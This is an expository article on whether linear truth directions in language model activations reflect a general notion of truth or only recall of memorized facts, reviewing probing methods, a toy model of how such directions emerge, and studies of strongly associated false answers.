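# Do truth directions in language models generalize beyond memorized facts?

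## What a truth direction is, and two explanations of it

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's activation space along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers find it by running many labelled statements through the model, recording the vector of numbers the model computes for each, and fitting a simple classifier to those vectors. On plain factual sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", the classifier often separates true from false almost perfectly. Researchers disagree about what the direction represents. It may represent truth in general, or it may indicate only that the model is retrieving a fact it memorized in training. Both explanations fit the sentences that most experiments use, but they predict different results for recent events, fiction, claims supplied in a prompt and answers the model has to calculate.

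### Hidden states, layers and probes

A language model predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, using that vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

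Information moves only forward through the text, so a word's vector can't carry information about later words. In "The earth is round", an example from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), only the vector for "round" draws on the whole sentence. If the model computes and stores a judgement about the whole statement, it should therefore be at the end, and most studies use the hidden state of the last word or the full stop.

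A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states. *Understanding Intermediate Layers using Linear Classifier Probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term for linear classifiers trained independently of the network under study. The language model stays fixed, and the probe's only input is the hidden state vector $h$. A linear probe subtracts the average hidden state $\mu$ from $h$, multiplies each number in the result by a weight, and adds up the products. With weights $w$, the score is $w \cdot (h - \mu)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ then converts the score into the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Each layer has its own truth direction, which is the weight vector $w$ of the probe trained on that layer's hidden states.

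The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, and a probe needs as much information to score 0 as to score 1. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities and applied them to negated ones, AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

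A high AUROC shows that the information is present in linear form. The model may still not use it, and a model may have a feature that a probe fails to find, as Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive Dissonance*.

### Two ways to construct the direction

Logistic regression picks the weights under which the correct labels are most probable. For statements with hidden states $h_i$ and labels $y_i$ (1 for true, 0 for false), it minimizes

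$$-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log \sigma(\theta \cdot h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(\theta \cdot h_i)) \right].$$

The mass-mean probe needs no such fitting. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones:

$$\theta_{mm} = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

The two can disagree, as a made-up example with two-dimensional activations shows. Suppose truth moves a hidden state by +1 along the first axis and falsehood moves it by −1. Suppose also that sentence length, which has nothing to do with truth, moves both coordinates by +2 for long sentences and −2 for short ones. Four statements would then have the activations below.

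| Statement | Hidden state | Mass-mean score | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, short | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, long | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, short | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 0), which lies exactly along the axis on which truth varies in this example. But the probe ranks only three of the four true–false pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.75, because a long false sentence outscores a short true one. When a line can separate the classes, logistic regression converges toward the direction with the widest gap between them. Here that direction is (1, −1), along which length cancels out and AUROC is 1. It classifies better than the mass-mean direction but points 45 degrees away from the truth axis.

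The difference matters when a researcher tries to change the model's behaviour. Adding (2, 0) to the long false sentence moves it from (1, 2) to (3, 2), the position of the long true sentence. Adding (1, −1) moves it to (2, 1), which the logistic probe scores as true even though no true sentence of that length produces that point.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced the mass-mean probe and a corrected version for test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The correction multiplies the direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary within each class. Marks and Tegmark prove that this recovers the logistic regression direction when the data are bell-shaped (Gaussian). Neither probe is consistently more accurate in practice. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared probes on recent models and found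 that logistic regression was among the most accurate and the mass-mean probe did reasonably well.

### What the work of 2023 and 2024 found

Earlier truth probes had failed on sentences containing "not", which suggested that they relied on something that merely accompanied truth in their training sentences. Marks and Tegmark built cleaner data and tested three sizes of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each dataset followed one template: "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", or "x is larger than y" for numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Other datasets contained negated versions of these statements or joined two of them. For the false city sentences, they drew wrong countries in proportion to each country's frequency in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.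 They also used only statements that the models were very likely to get right, which was sensible for a study of representation but filled the data with well-known facts.

To find where a truth signal might be located, Marks and Tegmark used patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. One prompt ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a label, TRUE or FALSE. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto. They copied states one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. States over the city name, over the claim's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt all had an effect. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the states over the claim's last word and full stop.

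The probes transferred well in the two larger models. Probes trained only on number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, regardless of the fitting method. A probe that relied on some quirk of number words should not classify them this accurately.

The probes might instead have been detecting how probable a sentence is as text, since true sentences are often more probable. Measured by the 70-billion-parameter model's own probabilities, truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for the city sentences and 0.95 for the Spanish ones. As a control, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely", made of nonfactual text whose final token was either the most probable continuation or the hundredth most probable. Probes trained on it did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where probable sentences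 are often false, such as negated sentences. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Text probability alone therefore cannot explain the probes that worked on both kinds of sentence.

Marks and Tegmark's interventions tested whether the direction affects the model's output. They added it to the hidden states of false Spanish translations, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction from city sentences and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, a gap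 we would expect from the toy example. But the mass-mean direction from the "likely" data also scored 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suspected that this was because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish set. If they are right, the interventions are weaker evidence against the text-probability explanation than the transfer tests are.

The basic result also holds in newer models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used the same protocol to train probes on plain statements, then tested them on held-out statements in chat format. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B.

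Single-template sentences are still a narrow test. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether one probe could work across very different tasks. A logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with falsehoods, was 82% accurate on held-out items from that benchmark but 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then gathered 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, trained on 14 kinds and tested on the other three. On those three, the mass-mean probe was about 70% accurate for Llama-2-7B-chat and 77% for Mistral-7B. Asking Llama-2-7B-chat directly whether the answers were correct gave 65% accuracy. Training on ten examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so variety in the data mattered more than the number of examples.

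Fine-tuning the entire model on the same data reached only 78% accuracy, compared with 70% for a single direction, even though fine-tuning allows far more freedom, so the tasks were hard for any method. Liu and colleagues add that a probe's accuracy is limited by what the model knows. One of the three test tasks was summarization, where a summary's correctness depends on the article and not on a memorized fact, and there the mass-mean probe was 71% to 76% accurate. This is only a hint of something broader than recall, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the false summaries and a probe might have responded to their style.

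### Truth, recall or plausibility

Under the general explanation, the truth direction encodes whether the model treats a statement as true, regardless of where the information came from. The hidden state at the end of the statement should shift the same way whether the model memorized the fact in training, got it from text two sentences earlier, or inferred it.

According to the recall explanation, the direction tracks whether the model is retrieving a memorized fact. "The city of Paris is in France" moves the hidden state along the direction because it matches something stored in the model's weights, called parametric knowledge. A true statement that matches nothing in the weights should not move the hidden state this way, even if the prompt has just established that it is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the sharpest version of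 this view, concluding that hidden states mainly reflect the recall of parametric knowledge and not truthfulness. Marks and Tegmark had already named "accurate factual recall" and "close association" as features that a model might represent on the way to a more abstract notion of truth.

A third possibility, separate from both, is that the direction could track plausibility. "The meeting began at ten" is a plausible sentence, though no stored fact makes it true. The "likely" control is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that the direction only represents next-token probability. It doesn't rule out subtler versions, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* still lists coherence and likelihood among the things its truth probes may track instead of belief.

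Ordinary test sentences cannot distinguish between the two explanations, however many are used. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, memorized and plausible. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can only label statements whose truth is beyond dispute, and that such statements tend to share other properties, such as being commonly believed, asserted in textbooks and easy to check online. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would pass every test built from these statements. They are also the facts that a model trained on large amounts of text is most likely to have memorized.

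*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an exact example of the same problem. When the training examples came only from contexts in which the model followed its instructions, nothing in them could distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. Further tests on the same kind of example did not reveal this ambiguity, which became visible only in cases where the two differed.

Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons come closest to such a case in the early work. A model may not judge "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" by recalling a stored sentence, yet the direction found on these comparisons also worked on statements about Spanish vocabulary. This suggests the direction reflects more than the recall of single facts. But the range of numbers was small, and the order of two-digit numbers is very familiar.

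### Having information and judging it

Testing a probe on facts the model never met may not decide between the explanations. Suppose the probe works on capital cities but drops to chance on the birthplaces of people who appear nowhere in the training data. That result would not necessarily show that the direction is only about memorized facts.

A general notion of truth does not supply missing facts, so the conclusion does not follow. Judging a claim requires both information that bears on it and a way to register whether the claim agrees with that information. The dispute over truth directions is only about the second. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) rely on the same distinction in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They require a belief-like representation to be accurate only on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, which excludes claims like "There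 are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". Even a person who understood perfectly what truth is could only guess whether that claim is true.

If a model has no information about which claims in a set are true, its hidden states have the same distribution for the true claims as for the false ones. The scores along any direction then also have the same distribution, so AUROC is 0.5, even for a direction fitted to those claims. The recall explanation and the general explanation both predict this result, since the model has nothing to retrieve or judge by, so observing it does not favor either explanation.

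A useful test therefore has to give the model information without relying on memorized facts. For example, a prompt might state that an invented town, Velmora, is in Chile. The researcher then compares the hidden states for "Velmora is in Chile" and "Velmora is in Kenya". The model has no stored facts about Velmora, so the two should not separate along the truth direction if the recall explanation is right, but should separate clearly if the general explanation is right. They should also separate if the direction tracks plausibility, because the prompt makes "Chile" the expected word, so the test also needs sentences in which the expected word makes the statement false. Researchers can also use arithmetic, because the model can calculate an answer it never stored, or false claims that the model's memory strongly suggests.

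In all of these designs, the researcher should first confirm that the model has the information, for instance by asking it directly. If the model answers correctly and the old probe still fails, the failure is evidence against the general explanation but doesn't refute it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general and narrow truth directions can exist in the same model. A probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of them, and it can then fail on new material even though the model contains a direction that would have worked.

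## How a truth signal can form out of memorized associations

Next-token training does not label sentences as true or false, so if a truth direction forms, it is probably because it improves the model's predictions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way this can happen, using a model small enough to analyse by hand. The model first memorizes which attribute belongs to which subject. It then compares each stated attribute with the memorized one, and the result separates true statements from false ones.

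### Why tracking truth could help prediction

Ravfogel and colleagues start from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to go on to write that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

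*MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus that labels whether each event in a text is a fact. Ravfogel and colleagues used the 71,274 event mentions whose labels were marked as certain, from 2,913 articles. About 2.1% of these were "certain-false". If such mentions occurred independently, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The observed rate was 0.090%, roughly twice as high.

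But Li and colleagues told annotators to judge from the text alone, so the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, not whether the text is accurate. "The planned attack never took place" contains a certain-false event even when the sentence is accurate, and a false claim stated flatly contains a certain-true one. The clustering therefore shows that reports of things that didn't happen tend to occur together, perhaps because some articles are about cancelled or failed events. The hypothesis is still plausible, since some writers are more reliable than others, but this corpus doesn't establish it.

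Ravfogel and colleagues built the hypothesis into artificial training data. Each example has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes. An example about capitals would be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random from the set of all attributes, $A$. A hidden bit $T$ records which happened, with $T=1$ for a true example and $T=0$ for a false one.

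Suppose the model has memorized $g$ and must predict the second attribute. Its loss in bits is $-\log_2$ of the probability it assigned to the token that appeared. If it ignores $T$, it does best by assigning a probability of about $\rho$ to the correct attribute and spreading the remaining $1-\rho$ evenly over the others. If it has inferred $T$, it can assign probability 1 to the correct attribute on true examples and spread its probability evenly on false ones. When $A$ is large, the losses are as follows.

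| Example | Frequency | Loss without $T$ | Loss with $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | $\rho$ | $-\log_2 \rho$ | 0 |
| False | $1-\rho$ | $\log_2 \lvert A\rvert - \log_2(1-\rho)$ | $\log_2 \lvert A\rvert$ |

The $\log_2 |A|$ terms cancel when we subtract one average loss from the other, which leaves

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

This is the binary entropy of $\rho$, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $\rho$. Tracking truth lowers the loss by 1 bit per example when half the examples are true, but by only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Most of that reduction comes from the rare false examples. With 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, the loss on the second attribute of a false example is 15.6 bits if the model ignores $T$ and 9 bits if it uses $T$.

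The model isn't given $T$, but it can almost always infer it by comparing the first attribute, $y$, with the memorized $g(x)$. In a false example, the random attribute is correct only 1 time in 512.

### How a match becomes a direction

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. A matrix $W$ transforms each token's vector before the averaging, and a normalization step then rescales the result to length 1. Each token has its own coordinate axis, so the contents of $W$ are easy to read. Write $e_x$ for the vector of an input token $x$, and $u_y$ for the output vector that makes $y$ more likely as the next token. After training, $W$ has approximately this form:

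$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y.$$

All four coefficients are positive, and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. A subject adds its memorized attribute to the prediction, an attribute adds its subject, and each subtracts itself.

If all the coefficients are 1, the sum for "France Paris" is zero, because France contributes "Paris minus France" and Paris contributes "France minus Paris". In "France Tokyo", the contributions are "Paris minus France" and "Japan minus Tokyo". Nothing cancels, so the sum has a squared length of 4. With other coefficients, the contributions in a true pair may not cancel completely, but the squared length is always greater for the false pair, by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

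Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear probe can't detect this difference before normalization. For example, the true pairs France–Paris and Japan–Tokyo together contain the same tokens as the false pairs France–Tokyo and Japan–Paris. Each hidden state is a sum of contributions from its tokens, so any linear score has the same total over the true pairs as over the false ones. It therefore can't place both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

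Normalization removes this obstacle. The hidden state at the attribute also contains the attribute's own vector and a marker for its position, each of length 1. If the position terms in $W$ cancel, adding the average of the two contributions gives a squared length of 2 for "France Paris" and 3 for "France Tokyo". The position marker starts out the same in every hidden state, so it carries no information about truth until dividing by the length shrinks it to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ in the true case and $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$ in the false case. A probe that reads only this coordinate, with a threshold of 0.64, then separates true from false perfectly.

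The same cancellation changes the next prediction. Suppose the second subject is Kenya, whose memorized attribute is Nairobi. After "France Paris", Nairobi has the highest score, and normalization enlarges its lead because the vector is short. After "France Tokyo", the memorized "Paris" left over from the first subject ties with Nairobi. The model therefore becomes less confident in its memory when the context suggests that the example is false.

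Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can quickly produce this form of $W$ in a simplified model. Two large steps on predicting $y$ from $x$, followed by one on predicting $y'$, are enough, up to errors that shrink as the number of subjects grows. Normalization is essential here too, because the gradients would not create most of the cancelling terms without it.

### Facts first, truth later

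In a second set of experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the model's parameters, including the token vectors and the attention pattern. The main version had one layer, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and hidden states of 256 numbers, and 99% of its training examples were true. Throughout training, they fitted logistic regression probes on sets with equal numbers of true and false examples.

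The model memorized the associations in fewer than 1,000 batches of 128 examples. By then it predicted over 99% of the true examples correctly, but it was just as confident in the memorized attribute on false examples, where that attribute is almost always wrong. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At around the same time, the model's confidence in the memorized attribute fell on false examples. This order makes sense if the signal comes from a comparison with the memorized attribute, because the model has to memorize the attribute first.

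As in the hand analysis, the probes failed before normalization and worked after it. At the end of training, their AUROC was 0.91 at the second subject but only 0.57 at the first attribute. In this model, the signal is strong where it is needed for the next prediction and weak at the end of the statement it concerns. Three-layer models computed the signal at the first attribute and then copied it forward in four out of five training runs, which is closer to what researchers see at the end of a statement in large models.

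Model capacity also mattered. With hidden states of 32 numbers, the probes stayed near chance. With 64, their AUROC was 0.92 for 512 subjects but 0.75 for 4,096.

False examples also had to be present for the direction to form in the fully trainable model. It still formed when 99.9% of examples were true, though later, but not when all of them were. If the first pair is always true, attending to it doesn't improve predictions, so a model with trainable attention learns to ignore it. The hand-analysed model develops the direction even from purely true data, because its attention always averages over every token.

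### Tests on natural language and pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues then used sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as which language a person speaks. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, and joined sentences into pairs that were both true or both false. Small transformers trained on these pairs went through the same sequence, and by the end the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. The experiment shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on four-token examples. It can't show that true sentences tend to appear with other true sentences in ordinary text, because the researchers built that correlation into the pairs. Each model also learned only one relation, so the experiment didn't test whether a direction learned on birthplaces would work on languages.

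Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences about languages with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. When two false sentences preceded a new one, the probability of the correct final word was about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that the model imitates a pattern of wrong answers in its prompt. When they added three times the mass-mean direction to the model's hidden states at layer 11, the correct word tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. So the direction affects how far the model relies on what it has memorized.

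They also followed the open model Pythia-6.9B through training, using copies its developers had saved along the way and released. Each prompt contained four statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model's top prediction completed the last statement correctly, how well a probe distinguished true contexts from false ones, and how much more uncertain the model was after a false context, measured by entropy.

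| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra uncertainty after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Here the truth signal grows alongside memorization, without the long gap between the two seen in the small model. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. That may be right, but many abilities improve together during training, so a joint rise is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

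Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Measurements in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) also count against a role for normalization. Marín gave six pretrained models 300 questions, each followed by either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer, and measured how far the answer moved the hidden state. Correct and incorrect answers moved it in different directions but almost equally far, with average distances differing by at most 5.5%. Two different words would move the state in different directions even if truth played no part, so the difference in direction doesn't identify the mechanism large models use. The similar distances suggest that these models don't rely on a large difference in length.

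### The comparison account

The general idea could hold without that mechanism. On a comparison account, the model retrieves the attribute it has memorized for the subject, compares it with the stated attribute, and encodes whether they match in the same way for many facts. The resulting signal is general, even though computing it requires a memorized association.

Unlike the recall explanation, this account explains how a model could distinguish true statements from ordinary false ones. "Paris is in Italy" can trigger the retrieval of "France" just as well as "Paris is in France" does, so the difference would appear only when the retrieved country is compared with the stated one. The account also explains how a probe can transfer between unrelated facts. In the hand-analysed model, a probe fitted to France and Japan would work on Kenya, because every match changes the same coordinate in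 the same way. If large models share the code across relations too, a probe could transfer from cities to Spanish vocabulary, as Marks and Tegmark found, even if the model has no notion of truth that covers every source of information.

In the toy model, a subject that never appeared in training contributes nothing to the sum, because its part of $W$ is still zero. With the same coefficients as before, the position coordinate is then about 0.63 for any familiar attribute, right or wrong. The probe therefore can't separate true statements about the subject from false ones, and their score lies between those of known truths and known falsehoods.

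The account seems to describe part of the signal in pretrained models. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers that 12 models had given to questions from four datasets. They then stopped later tokens from attending to the key words of the question. Some of the probes' predictions changed, as we would expect if the signal depends on comparing the answer with something retrieved from the question. Others hardly changed, even when Luo and colleagues removed the question, so in those cases the probes must have been using cues in the answer itself, a source of signal that the toy model lacks.

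The verdicts that depended on the question tended to involve well-known entities and correct answers, while the others tended to involve obscure entities. This fits the idea that the question-dependent verdicts rely on comparing the answer with a stored fact. However, the link with correct answers could have another cause. If blocking the question simply pushes a probe towards "wrong", mostly "correct" verdicts will flip, and answers that get a "correct" verdict are more often correct. In a separate test on correct answers only, Luo and colleagues replaced the subject in the question with a different one. Verdicts in the question-dependent group again flipped much more often than the others, which suggests the grouping is real.

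*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) provides weaker evidence. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single direction reached an AUROC of 0.94 on common facts but 0.79 on CounterFact, where the model could complete only 32% of the sentences correctly. Any account predicts some decline when the model lacks the information. In all 14 small models tested, attention outputs also separated true from false better than feed-forward outputs did at the layer where truth was most readable. Vicidomini read the states at the full stop, where information about earlier words can arrive only through attention, whatever the model does with it. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the model compares subject and attribute, although such a comparison would need attention to bring them together.

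### What the toy model leaves out

In the artificial data, the true attribute is also the one that most often follows its subject, and the model has no other way to tell what is true. If a training corpus repeated a misconception more often than the correct answer, the model would memorize the misconception in the same way and treat it as a match. If this account is right, a model can process strongly associated errors through the same mechanism as correctly recalled facts.

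The false attributes are also random, so a model gains little by learning any particular falsehood. Real falsehoods are often systematic. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested how much this matters by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave that solution and every error the generator could produce. A model that only copied the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, models of every size tested scored between 44% and 49%, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter.

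The result didn't hold for every false rule, since one that changed only the first multiplication in each problem gave 56% at the same size. Krestnikov also measured which answers the models preferred, not their hidden states. Still, the preference for truth that appeared with random errors usually disappeared when the errors were consistent. A truth direction may therefore form less easily against a coherent set of false beliefs than against random errors.

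The toy model also has only one relation, no negation and no logical links between facts. A real model must keep a person's birthplace separate from their language, and can sometimes reject a claim because that claim contradicts another.

The toy model can judge a claim only from memory. It can't check "Velmora is in Chile" against an earlier sentence in the prompt, or check a sum by calculating it. Pretrained models can do some of this. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that help detect arithmetic errors by checking whether numbers in a written solution agree. Such comparisons may not feed the same truth direction, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions were reliable mainly for factual recall. If the comparison that produces a truth direction uses only memorized attributes, the direction will fail on new information,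 however well it transfers between known facts. A direction that first formed out of memorized associations could still come to represent truth more generally if the comparison also uses attributes from the prompt or from a calculation.

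## When the model recalls a strong association that is false

What a model recalls is usually true, but it can be false when training has tied a subject strongly to a wrong attribute. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" might answer "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". If hidden states track recall, they should look similar for this error and for a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues based their case for the recall explanation on such errors.

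### Sorting errors by their link to the subject

Cheang and colleagues took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into an unfinished sentence about the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. (Birthplace was not included, so the Obama example is only an illustration.) LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed each sentence with their most probable words. An automatic check compared the answers with the database, and another language model judged unclear cases.

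The next step was to find out which wrong answers depended on what the model had stored about the person. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the person's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it, and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the original distribution over possible next tokens, $Q$ the distribution after blocking and $M$ the average of the two, then

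$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions have no token in common. Suppose blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.8 to 0.1. If we lump all other tokens together, the divergence is about 0.40. For a guess such as "Portland", whose probability falls only from 0.20 to 0.15, the divergence is about 0.003.

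Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

| Answer | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Wrong, associated with the subject | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Wrong, unassociated | 7,381 | 7,655 |

This threshold is strict, because some correct answers must fall below their own average and would have counted as unassociated if they had been wrong. The unassociated group therefore probably includes errors that depend moderately on the subject.

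Associated errors occurred mostly with famous people. Among the least popular subjects, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. So users are likely to encounter the errors that matter most for this test when they ask about familiar topics.

### How similar the errors look to correct answers

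In LLaMA's hidden states, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. The states over the person's name had almost the same average length in both cases, while for unassociated errors they were up to about 5% shorter in the middle layers. By layer 25, the states at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, varied widely for both correct answers and associated errors, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each group. The states for unassociated errors were more alike, at about 0.5, presumably because little information about the particular person had reached that token.

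Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. They trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, tested on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. The table shows the AUROC for LLaMA.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state over the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
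| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes were retrained for each kind of error, so a failure to transfer does not fully explain the low scores on associated errors. But the two scores below 0.5 come from answer probability and popularity. The hidden-state and attention probes scored between 0.58 and 0.69.

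Popularity alone gave 0.87 on unassociated errors, so a probe could do well on them by detecting unfamiliar people rather than truth. On associated errors, where popularity was useless, the last-token probe reached 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72. Mistral's last-token score was 0.63. The states therefore carry some information about correctness beyond popularity and answer probability. Part of that information could come from the mix of relations. If a model is right about birth dates more often than about spouses, for example, a probe can gain accuracy by detecting which relation the question is about.

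Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It refused questions that led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to them.

Larger models have the same problem. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They grouped the models' answers by how often the people and things in the question and the answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Linear probes and every other detector they tried got worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest overlap.

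### Does the model have the right answer?

Cheang and colleagues' result follows partly from how they labelled the errors. They counted an error as associated only if the output depended heavily on attention to the subject, so associated errors must resemble correct answers in that respect. In reply, they point to separate interventions in which they corrupted the hidden states over the subject and at the last token. Both interventions changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.

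These interventions partly depend on the labels. If blocking attention to the person's name changes the output, corrupting the states over the name should change it too. The similar lengths of the subject states are better evidence, because measuring them doesn't involve the output.

A more serious problem is that the models may not have stored the right answer in the associated cases. If a model links a singer only to the wrong spouse, even a perfectly general truth signal would give that false claim a high score.

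Wang and colleagues' other main experiment has this limitation by design. They trained models on invented people whose surnames predicted attributes such as birth city with a chosen probability. As they strengthened this link, linear probes got worse at detecting made-up answers about people absent from the training data. But the models could not have learned those people's true attributes. Probes that worked when the link was weak were probably detecting unfamiliar names, and a strong surname pattern made such names look familiar.

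A model that answers wrongly may still have the right answer stored in its weights. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under at least one tested condition, such as a different wording of the question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as recalled if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, including two that asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning.

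These percentages may not apply to LLaMA-3-8B, because Calderon and colleagues found that larger models store more facts. In models the size of those Cheang and colleagues tested, many associated errors may occur because the model hasn't stored the fact. Others may occur because it fails to retrieve a fact it has stored, especially since associated errors are concentrated on famous people.

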